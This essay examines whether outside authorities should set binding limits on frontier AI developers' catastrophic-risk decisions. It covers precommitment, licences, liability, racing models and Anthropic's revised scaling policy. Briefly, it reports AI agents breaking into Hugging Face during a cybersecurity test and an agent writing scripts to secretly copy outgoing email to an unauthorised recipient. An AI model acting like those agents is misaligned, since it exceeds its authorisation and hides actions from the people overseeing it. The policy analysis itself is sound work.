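# Binding outside limits on AI developers' catastrophic risk decisions, set before a catastrophe

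## The decision to accept a small chance of catastrophe, and who can limit it

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They largely decide for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to train, use and release, and some of those decisions carry a small chance of catastrophe. Governments, researchers and the companies disagree about whether outsiders should limit such decisions in advance, and how.

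For example, a developer might finish testing a new model and find no sign that it could guide a novice through building a biological weapon, but be unable to rule it out. When pressed for a number, the testers tell the chief executive that releasing the model has perhaps a one in a thousand chance of causing a disaster with many deaths. A rival will release a comparable model within weeks. The chief executive can release the model now or first spend months on further safeguards.

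The case is hypothetical, but companies are having this argument. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, and that some wanted new training to stop. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Anthropic replied that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It is still hard for outsiders to judge how serious the problem is. Portfolio's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same report, notes that many of the claims about unreleased models come from anonymous insiders and are not backed by comparable measurements.

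More testing would shrink the remaining chance but not remove it. A model that seems to lack a dangerous capability may show it once someone prompts it differently, trains it further or gives it more tools, as the Carnegie Endowment explained in a 2024 primer on safety commitments. The developer also can't easily ask its rival to wait. Agreements between competitors to go slower can breach competition law, so Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) offer the companies legal advice on such agreements in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

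### Training, internal use and release

A developer accepts risk at three moments, the last of which is release. The first comes before training. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it exists, and once it exists someone can steal it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives this as the reason governments have tied extra scrutiny to the amount of computing power used in a training run. The amount is a crude proxy for danger, but a regulator can know it before training starts.

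The second moment comes when the company starts using the finished model internally, to write code, run experiments or take tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, without any customer having to do anything. An Anthropic spokesperson likewise told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Portfolio reports that Anthropic holds that its responsibility starts with training, and says it has already delayed the first, largest stage of training for one recent model.

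Releasing a model adds risk from its users, some of whom are malicious. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone who has them can remove its safeguards. A limit that applies only at release does not address two risks that arise earlier.

### Tail risks, incidents and catastrophes

The one-in-a-thousand chance in the example is a tail risk, a small probability of a very large loss. If the loss is $1 billion, the expected loss is $1 million, which a large developer could treat as a minor expense. If the loss is a million lives, the expected loss is a thousand lives. The estimate of severity matters as much as the estimate of probability, and is usually less reliable.

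Tail risks also add up. If each of *n* decisions carries an independent probability *p* of catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a hundred decisions spread over several companies and years, each with a one-in-a-thousand risk, that is about 9.5 per cent, though no single executive accepted a risk that large. The chance of no catastrophe would still be about nine in ten, so a clean history would be weak evidence about whether the risk per decision was one in a thousand or zero.

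Some insiders would not call the chance small. Portfolio, citing Reuters, reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His estimate is a personal judgement about AI as a whole, not a measurement of any one model.

Recent laws and bills set the threshold for catastrophe far below extinction, at about 50 people killed or seriously injured, or 1 billion dollars in damage. An incident is any event in which an AI system did or enabled something unsafe or unauthorised, whatever the damage. A near miss is an incident that could have become a catastrophe but did not.

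Sorting real events into these categories takes judgement. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. This was an incident but hardly a near miss, because the worst likely result was a leak of email. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to classify. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that similar events could easily occur in financial markets, where the damage might be far greater. Whether the break-in was a near miss depends on how similar those events would be to it, and people who agree on all the facts of the case can still disagree about that.

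### Ulysses, and who holds the rope

Precommitment means fixing a later choice now so that it is hard to change when the time comes. In the standard example, from the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to keep rowing no matter what he says.

*Rational Self-Commitment* (Verbeek, 2007) restates a definition that the social theorist Jon Elster drew from the story. People commit themselves if they act now so that the options open to them at the moment of choice are a proper subset of those they would otherwise have had. Binding themselves must also be easier and less burdensome than resisting temptation later. A developer that only announces its good intentions fails this test because all its options remain open, even if some may now be embarrassing to take.

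Verbeek himself thinks a decision can carry weight without external enforcement. People who expect time pressure and last-minute mistakes have good reason to settle a matter early and not revisit it. Choosing otherwise is then still possible but irrational for them, and only new information gives them grounds to reopen the question. A company's safety policy is a plan of this sort. It can be sincere and shape what staff do every day, but the company decides what counts as new information.

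The economist Thomas Schelling found the same weakness in promises to oneself. He observed that the law does not enforce them because the person who receives a promise can always release the person who made it, and here they are the same person. Schelling (1982), *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, gives the example of Dr Jekyll, who may ask a clinic to lock him up for his own good, but the clinic must release him when Mr Hyde demands to leave. Enlisting in the army is more binding, because the army has its own interest in the contract and will not let a recruit go just because he has changed his mind.

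Self-binding is a developer's precommitment through its own policy, which it can also amend. An outside limit is a constraint that the developer cannot lift by itself. The Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", under which a developer whose model has a certain dangerous capability delays use or further development until certain safeguards are in place. A company can adopt such a commitment voluntarily, or a regulator can enforce it. The two cases differ in who decides whether the condition holds and who may rewrite the commitment.

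An outsider who holds a company to a limit can also release the company from it. In Schelling (1956), *An Essay on Bargaining*, a house buyer bets a third party 5,000 dollars that he will pay no more than 16,000 for a house. He would lose the bet by paying more, so the seller has to accept his price unless the seller can find the third party and pay for the buyer's release. The bet only moves the bargaining to someone who may be harder to reach. A regulator whom a company can lobby, or a minister who can grant exemptions, is like that third party. The commitment is firmer in Schelling's example of a government negotiator whose limits are set by statute, at a time when everyone knows that Congress will not meet to change it.

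The comparison with Ulysses suggests that a company needs protection from its own future weakness, which may be true of a chief executive with a rival weeks behind. But a smoker who breaks a resolution mostly harms himself, whereas a developer that goes ahead endangers people who had no part in the choice. They have a reason to want a limit even if the company's resolve never weakens. In Elster (2000), *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his book *Ulysses Unbound*, he recalls an objection from the historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that political actors only want to tie other people's hands. Elster found that too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions as self-binding. He adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A developer that asks for a law is likewise asking for its rivals to stop when it stops, which may be prudent, self-serving or both.

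In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay with the same title as Elster's book, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A developer that wants to relax a limit may be giving in to competition, or it may have learned that the limit was pointless. Verbeek illustrates the second possibility with an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls repellent but knows that he will probably change his mind. The boy would be foolish to bind himself to lifelong chastity, because his later self will be right about what is good for him then. Schelling was also uneasy about the people doing the binding. He first thought it obvious that the crew should hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burned his wound clean, but then noticed that he, Schelling, was not the one facing the hot iron. Legislators who set a stopping point years ahead are in a similar position, since they will not bear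 the burden of the pause.

### Who has to prove what

Three instruments can give an outsider the power to limit the catastrophic risk a developer takes. They differ mainly in who must prove their case to whom, and therefore in what happens when neither side can.

A stopping rule names in advance the condition under which training, use or release must stop. Usually the authority has to show that the condition holds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft law of this kind that Anthropic shared with members of Congress in 2026. The Department of Commerce could block a model only by persuading a federal judge of a foreseeable, near-term risk on the scale of a catastrophe, arising from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In the opening example, the department's evidence would be a report of tests that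 found nothing and an estimate of one in a thousand, and it might well lose. A rule can ease that burden with an earlier trigger, for instance by requiring a stop when tests suggest that a dangerous capability is near.

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain before starting an activity. Belfield sketches a regime in which regulators would eventually approve particular training runs, as they already approve rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments, and would decide again before release. An unsatisfied regulator could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. The same test report and the same one in a thousand chance lead to the opposite result here, because the developer must wait until it has satisfied the regulator.

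A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Builders and operators of nuclear power plants prepare them, and Belfield suggests that AI developers might submit one before a large training run, covering expected capabilities, security and testing plans. A safety case does not itself permit or forbid anything, so it needs a reviewer who can refuse approval. It also needs a risk threshold, the highest probability or severity of harm that a rule or policy accepts, because "acceptably safe" has no fixed meaning without one.

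| Instrument | Who must show what | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping rule | The authority shows danger | The developer goes ahead |
| Licence | The developer satisfies the authority first | The developer waits |
| Safety case | The developer argues for safety, with evidence | It depends on whether the reader can refuse |
| Disclosure duty | The developer reports; nobody proves safety or danger | The developer goes ahead |
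| Liability | Victims show responsibility after the harm | The developer goes ahead and may pay later |

So far, American law on frontier models mostly requires developers to disclose information. The California, New York and Illinois statutes centre on transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These duties let outsiders see what a company is doing and may shame it into caution, but the company still decides whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe.

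Liability also leaves the decision with the developer, and relies on the fear of paying damages to limit the risk it takes. That fear weakens when a company is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for the harm it may cause. A firm worth 100 billion dollars has no more to lose from a trillion-dollar disaster than from one that costs 100 billion.

### What "in advance" means in late 2026

An organisation's incident record is its history of incidents and near misses, and its responses to them. Frontier developers now have such records, and they are growing. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) indicates their scale. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical until months after they happened. According to Baker Botts, none of the incidents that the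 leading companies have disclosed caused more than 1 billion dollars in damage or widespread deaths. Because incidents have already happened, setting limits in advance can now only mean setting them before the first catastrophe.

In the United States, Congress would have to set binding limits on that timetable. Several bipartisan bills would require audits or evaluations before release, or create powers to shut systems down, but none has become law, and federal policy relies mainly on voluntary safeguards, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The president opposes binding rules. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

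Supporters of outside limits argue that a company in a race will accept more risk than the people exposed to it would, so someone the company cannot overrule must set the limit beforehand. Supporters of self-binding answer that developers know their systems best and can correct a bad rule quickly. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, accordingly sees the voluntary pledge published by the White House and leading companies as a welcome path towards self-regulation. Those who would rather wait think that nobody yet knows enough about the dangers to write good rules, and that liability will give developers enough reason to be careful until somebody does.

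## The case for limits set from outside and in advance

Supporters of outside limits rest much of their case on the claim that a frontier developer can estimate the odds of a catastrophe correctly, mean well and still accept more risk than the people exposed to it should want. A company bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, and if it holds back, a rival may go ahead anyway. Careful people may also make a plan and months later think it wrong, even if they have learned nothing new about the danger still ahead.

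### A developer asks for binding rules

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for binding rules in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Until then, he writes, Anthropic had mostly supported transparency laws, because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them. Rules written that early could easily have missed the real risks. He had seen this happen when Anthropic's own safety policy fixed a list of requirements for future models. Items that turned out to matter very little could take up 95 per cent of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks weren't on the list. A legislature will find it much harder than a company to rewrite such a list.

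Amodei thinks the evidence now exists. He says Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, upended cybersecurity around the world and showed that frontier models could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI systems acting on their own may come not long after. He compares AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if they are badly designed, and he would base AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation safety regulator. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine the most capable models, and the government could block or reverse a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He would limit the power to those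 areas and add protections against political favouritism, because he doubts that either governments or companies can safely have full control of AI.

This is only partly an argument for acting in advance. Amodei waited for evidence of one danger, cyberattacks, and now wants limits on others that he is still forecasting. He acknowledges that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem he calls the Collingridge dilemma. Anyone who thinks a biological catastrophe would give less warning than the cyber risks did has a reason to act sooner than he did. The power he asks for applies to the release of models, so it would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face.

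Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its own dominance. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework that Anthropic published with the essay would cover only developers that train very large models and either have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This would exempt small start-ups, but not a challenger that was catching up with Anthropic. The suspicion is reasonable, but the economic argument for limits does not depend on who makes it.

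### Harm that nobody can pay for

The legal scholar Noam Kolt, who writes about rare and very large harms from AI, argues that developers invest too little in safety because they are under pressure to outpace their competitors and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their systems cause. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on outsiders an externality.

The chief executive in the earlier example, who faces a one in a thousand chance of disaster, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the company gains $20 billion by releasing the model now rather than after months of work on safeguards. The company is worth $1 trillion, so it can't lose more than that. A catastrophe would cost society $50 trillion. If *p* is the extra probability of catastrophe from releasing now, the company's expected loss is *p* × $1 trillion, so releasing now is profitable as long as *p* is below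 20 billion ÷ 1 trillion, or 2 per cent. Society's expected loss is *p* × $50 trillion, so society breaks even at 0.04 per cent, or one in 2,500.

If the risk is between those two figures, the company gains from a release that makes society worse off. At a risk of one in a thousand, for example, the company accepts an expected loss of $1 billion to gain $20 billion, while the expected loss to society is $50 billion. The chief executive can estimate the risk accurately and still release the model.

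The example leaves out the benefit to customers of getting a better model sooner. If that is included, an earlier release might be worth $100 billion in total. Society would then break even at a risk of 0.2 per cent, so a release with a one-in-a-thousand risk would be justified. An earlier release would have to be worth $1 trillion in total to justify the company's own limit of 2 per cent. The company still has an incentive to take too much risk, but the size of the excess depends on estimates of benefit and severity that nobody can make with much confidence.

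Liability is the usual remedy. If courts could make the company pay the full $50 trillion, its break-even point would also fall to 0.04 per cent. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers know more about their models than any agency does, which favours liability. But they could not pay for a very large disaster and might never be sued for it, which both favour regulation. After an engineered epidemic, for example, victims might never learn whether a model had helped the attacker, or which one.

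In an earlier working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, though he did not mean that regulation should replace liability. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, found that neither regulation nor liability is necessarily better, because regulators lack perfect information and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better for society than using either alone.

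The large developers are probably not judgment-proof for ordinary liabilities. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, asked whether frontier developers could survive a $20 billion bill, which he took to be about the most that commercial insurers would cover. He thought it extremely unlikely that such a bill would exhaust the assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, whose net assets run to hundreds of billions of dollars. He expected that smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. OpenAI's position was unclear because it would have to persuade investors to put in more money straight after a disaster, and Anthropic's was similar.

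Those judgements date from 2025, when Trout put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion. By October 2026 the company was preparing to go public at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to a New York Times report cited in a Common Dreams opinion piece. A company worth that much has a great deal to lose from a $20 billion bill. Even a much smaller developer could pay for $1 billion in damage, the lower end of what recent laws count as catastrophe, and the fear of a lawsuit could make it more careful.

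Liability becomes a weaker deterrent well before the damage reaches a developer's market value. Most of that value reflects expected future profits, which investors would mark down as soon as the disaster became public. Insurance would not add much, since Trout puts the surplus behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States at about $1.1 trillion. So liability can deter a large developer from harms of tens of billions of dollars, and perhaps somewhat more. If a $2 trillion company handed over everything it owned after a $50 trillion catastrophe, it would cover at most 4 per cent of the loss.

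The Common Dreams piece bases this argument on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The writer argues that the state grants this privilege on the assumption that insurance, regulation or some other form of compensation will deal with the harm a company does to others. After an explosion at a chemical plant, insurers, bonds and compensation funds can pay for the damage. Nobody could pay after a catastrophe on the largest scale, so the writer concludes that only regulation beforehand works, including the legal authority to halt an activity. This is right about extinction, which would leave no claimants or courts, but too sweeping for a disaster that costs a few billion dollars, where insurance and similar tools still work.

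### Rivals who would both rather stop

A rival makes the problem worse than it is for a company alone, even if both companies would suffer fully from the catastrophe. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan (2026) models a race between two identical players to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. His model is mainly about the United States and China, but he says its logic holds for any number of players.

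One player, the leader, deploys first. Deployment costs *I*, and the system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, it creates value *V*, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share *S*. If it is unsafe, each player loses *D*, whoever deployed it. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds *I* ÷ ((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not depend on *D*. But the leader's payoff is positive only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ ((1 − *S*)π). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". A player there expects to lose by deploying, but deploys anyway because it expects to lose more if it lets its rival deploy.

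As an invented example, suppose deployment costs $0.1 trillion, the leader's prize is $2 trillion and second place gets nothing. Deployment has a 90 per cent chance of being safe, and if it isn't, each player loses $50 trillion. The leader's expected loss is $3.3 trillion (1.8 − 5 − 0.1), and the follower's is $5 trillion. Leading is better by $1.7 trillion, so both race. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the expected losses would be $8.3 trillion and $10 trillion, and leading would still be better by $1.7 trillion. The incentive to race would be the same, but it would take a larger prize to make deployment worth the risk, so the suicide region would be wider.

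The pressure to race increases if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Tan adds a "saviour premium", equal to *D* multiplied by the player's estimate of how much likelier it is than its rival to deploy safely. If a player puts its own chance at 90 per cent and its rival's at 85, the premium in the example is $2.5 trillion, more than the prize. The more such a player fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to hurry. Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as reasoning of this kind.

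Tan lists several limits on applying this result to real companies: the players are identical, they face the same loss, and they cannot choose how much to spend on safety. He also assumes that the winner takes nearly everything. Several companies now sell comparable AI models, so the prize may be shared more evenly, but with the numbers above, leading would stay attractive until the follower received about 47 per cent of it.

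The result depends much more on the assumption that the rival will go ahead regardless, and with the same chance of disaster. Tan compares deploying first only with deploying second, and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys. If waiting gave a 35 per cent chance that the rival would wait too, leaving both with a payoff of zero, the expected loss from waiting would fall to $3.25 trillion, slightly less than the loss from leading. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, a chance of about 17 per cent would be enough to make waiting the better choice, so the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide before the race whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

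The model is therefore weak evidence that developers are trapped, but it shows how an outside limit could help them. In the example, both developers would prefer a payoff of zero to a loss of several trillion, but neither can secure that outcome alone if it expects the other to go ahead. Tan thinks voluntary pause agreements are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. A rule that binds both developers would stop either from going ahead, so neither would lose out to the other by waiting.

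He also suggests requiring a developer to post collateral before deployment and forfeit it if it deploys without independent safety certification. In his calculation, the full remedy requires collateral of twice *D*, or $100 trillion in the example. He admits nobody could raise that much, but any smaller amount would still discourage the first mover somewhat. He also does not expect a limited disaster to slow the race by itself. A frightened player would raise its estimate of *D*, but *D* cancels out, so the disaster would help only if it led someone to change the rules. If he is right, waiting for the first serious disaster gains little.

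An American law does not bind a Chinese company. The Common Dreams writer treats this as an ordinary collective-action problem, of the kind that countries solve with treaties and inspections, and notes that inspectors could check both the few factories that make the most advanced chips and the huge data centres that frontier training needs. This answer is reasonable in principle, but the same piece reports that after his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump rejected cooperation on AI beyond a channel for discussing incidents. For now, a national limit would therefore remove only the domestic part of the race.

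### Choosing without reliable odds

Both the break-even example and the racing model depend on the probability of catastrophe, and nobody has a reliable estimate of it, which opponents of regulation have raised as an objection. The computer scientists behind *AI Snake Oil* argue that estimates of extinction risk are too uncertain to guide policy, and that the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The law professor Matthew Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that governments already act on risks they cannot calculate precisely, including pandemics and climate change.

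Tokson proposes to choose by "maximin", which means picking the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the break-even example, the worst outcome of allowing the release is a loss of $50 trillion, and the worst outcome of delaying it is $20 billion in forgone gains. Maximin therefore leads to delay, and nobody has to estimate *p*.

Maximin would still recommend delay if the chance of catastrophe were one in a trillion. Tokson avoids this by reserving the rule for "nontrivial" risks, but judging which risks are trivial takes at least a rough estimate of how likely they are. The worst outcome of delay may also be much worse than losing $20 billion. If the limit let a reckless foreign rival take the lead, delay might end in catastrophe too, and maximin would then be little help in choosing between them. Tokson accepts that regulation could be wrong where its likely downsides outweigh the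 harm it prevents.

He also defends the estimates. On his reading of a survey, most AI experts put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. He suggests breaking the question into three parts that have precedents and multiplying their probabilities. The parts are that people build AI more capable than themselves, that it pursues goals that conflict with theirs, and that the less capable species does not survive the conflict. This is a sensible approach, but the answer is imprecise. If each part could be anywhere from 10 to 50 per cent, the product runs from 0.1 to 12.5 per cent. A range that wide can justify giving somebody the power to stop a release, but they could not use it to decide which release to stop.

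### Plans that change without new information

Kolt takes a more moderate position than maximin. He would keep cost-benefit analysis but have regulators give greater weight to the worst outcomes. Finance has a standard tool for this, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss across a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst. At 10 per cent, it leaves out the better nine-tenths of outcomes. At 100 per cent, it is the ordinary average, and as the percentage shrinks towards zero it approaches maximin.

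A cautious developer could adopt such a measure as company policy, apply it honestly at every decision, and still abandon its own plans. Gagne and Dayan (2021), who study how people and machines make risky decisions, explain in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* that holding the share fixed at every stage is time-inconsistent. Someone who follows the rule today may prefer a plan that they will reject tomorrow under the same rule.

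For example, a company judges its options by the average loss in the worst 60 per cent of outcomes. In stage one, it faces an even chance of losing 10. If it avoids that loss, it can either accept a sure loss of 1, such as the cost of a safeguard, or skip the safeguard and face an even chance of losing 1.1 or nothing. The table gives the average loss in the worst 60 per cent of outcomes, so lower is better.

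| Choice in stage two | Judged before stage one | Judged after a good stage one |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 1 | 8.50 | 1.00 |
| Coin flip between 1.1 and 0 | 8.52 | 0.92 |

Before stage one, the company plans to pay for the safeguard. It considers only the worst 60 per cent of outcomes. The loss of 10 takes up 50 of those 60 percentage points, which leaves 10 for the worst results of stage two. With the coin flip, those results are all losses of 1.1, which is more than the 1 the company would pay for the safeguard. After a good stage one, the loss of 10 can no longer happen, so the worst 60 per cent comes entirely from stage two and includes some cases where the coin flip loses nothing. The company therefore skips the safeguard, although the odds in stage two have not changed.

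The company in this story has loosened its standard only because of good luck. Nobody has given in to temptation and no rival has appeared, so the case differs from that of Ulysses.

This does not show that real developers behave this way. Gagne and Dayan simulated individual decision-makers, with conditions such as anxiety in mind, and they offer no evidence about companies. The difference in the table is tiny, and it disappears for a company that minimises its average loss, because such a company would prefer the coin flip throughout. In practice, a developer may also learn something about its models from a quiet first stage, and changing the plan could then be sensible.

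A company could also fix the inconsistency itself. In the version that Gagne and Dayan call precommitted, the company keeps judging everything from the starting point. After a good stage one it would consider only the worst 20 per cent of stage two, because the original plan counted only that share, and it would pay for the safeguard as intended. Their nested version applies the same 60 per cent to each stage, working backwards from the last, and leads the company to plan on the coin flip from the start. Both versions are consistent but lead to different decisions about the safeguard, so requiring only consistency would not necessarily give a regulator more safety. The example gives a company a reason to precommit, but does not show that somebody else must hold it to its plan.

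Plans may also lapse for more ordinary reasons, and companies do revise their safety pledges. The Common Dreams piece cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 per cent of it. Such contracts make a pause more expensive for a company, whatever its policy on risk. The piece therefore calls for any future licence to include a power to pause training or release, which no such contract could override.

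## The case for letting developers bind themselves

Supporters of self-binding count it as an advantage that companies revise their safety plans. Staff who know the models well can rewrite a bad rule in weeks, and their experience shows which rules work before any of them become law.

Anthropic's testing schedule is a small example. The company's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months. Staff found that the deadline led them to test often rather than thoroughly, so in October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. If a statute had fixed the interval at three months, the hurried tests might have continued until legislators changed the law.

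A company's policy can also make it build safeguards it might otherwise put off. In a review of its policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union later began to require them. The research organisation GovAI agrees in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that company frameworks served as a foundation for these rules. But California and New York mainly adopted the requirement to write and publish a framework, and left out the promise to pause that Anthropic's had included.

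### How an if-then commitment works

That promise was an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, worked through an example in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment.

The "if" in an if-then commitment is a capability. In Karnofsky's example, a model can coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage. The person has a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise.

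The "then" part requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably withstand determined attempts to extract such advice, and it must store the weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to get them. If it can't do both, it must not release or keep the model. In practice, it would have to pause development earlier, once tests suggest that the capability is near.

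People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment to add safeguards if tests find a dangerous capability. Someone who expects the capability next year can expect the safeguards then, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for little more than the tests.

The tests are the weak point. Nobody can run the direct experiment, which would be to give novices the model and see whether they manage to build and release a weapon. Researchers can set them harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but such studies are slow and expensive. In 2024 most tests, such as questions about biology, were much easier than the real task. A model that does badly on these questions is probably not a good weapons adviser, but doing well doesn't show that it is one.

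Karnofsky expected companies to experiment with these commitments first, and thought that regulators might be able to build on the results after about two years. He wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the eventual regulations should be stricter than the rules companies would choose for themselves. He also suggested that early commitments could contain an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival that had made no such promise was close to building more capable models.

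### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy had no such escape in its central promise. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The policy grouped the required safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Anthropic described the second and third in detail but left the fourth and above mostly undefined until it knew more, so the promise was vaguest for the most dangerous models.

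Anthropic replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026 with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if a model could help a team that has expert support make new biological weapons, the policy recommends that developers show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get catastrophic help from it. Anthropic itself promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, over a wider range of uses. It says of the industry standards that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

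In return, Anthropic offered more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a sufficiently capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. It will grade itself against these goals but does not treat them as hard commitments.

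Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement, since the research organisation RAND judges that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic could have made the levels it had not yet defined easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

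Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. Its reasoning is close to what keeps both players racing in Tan's model.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments could be relied on. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety but to do nothing that would interfere much with its business.

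Some of the company's reasons are better than others. RAND's finding is a serious objection to promising a safeguard that nobody can build, but under the old promise the company would have paused in that case. The ambiguity of the tests makes it harder to persuade other companies and governments that a danger has arrived, but it does not explain why Anthropic should drop its own promise to pause. Under the old policy, the company had responded to ambiguity by adding safeguards. The race is a real problem, but it was foreseeable. Karnofsky's escape clause shows that people working on these policies were planning for it by 2024.

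### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic still provides for pausing in some cases. An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when it will delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. The last row of the table is inferred from what the appendix omits.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a clear and significant lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
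| All close competitors can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A close competitor cannot | No commitment to delay |

The chief executive in the opening example is only weeks ahead of a rival, which is not a significant lead. A policy like this one would not require a delay unless there were strong evidence that the rival is careful.

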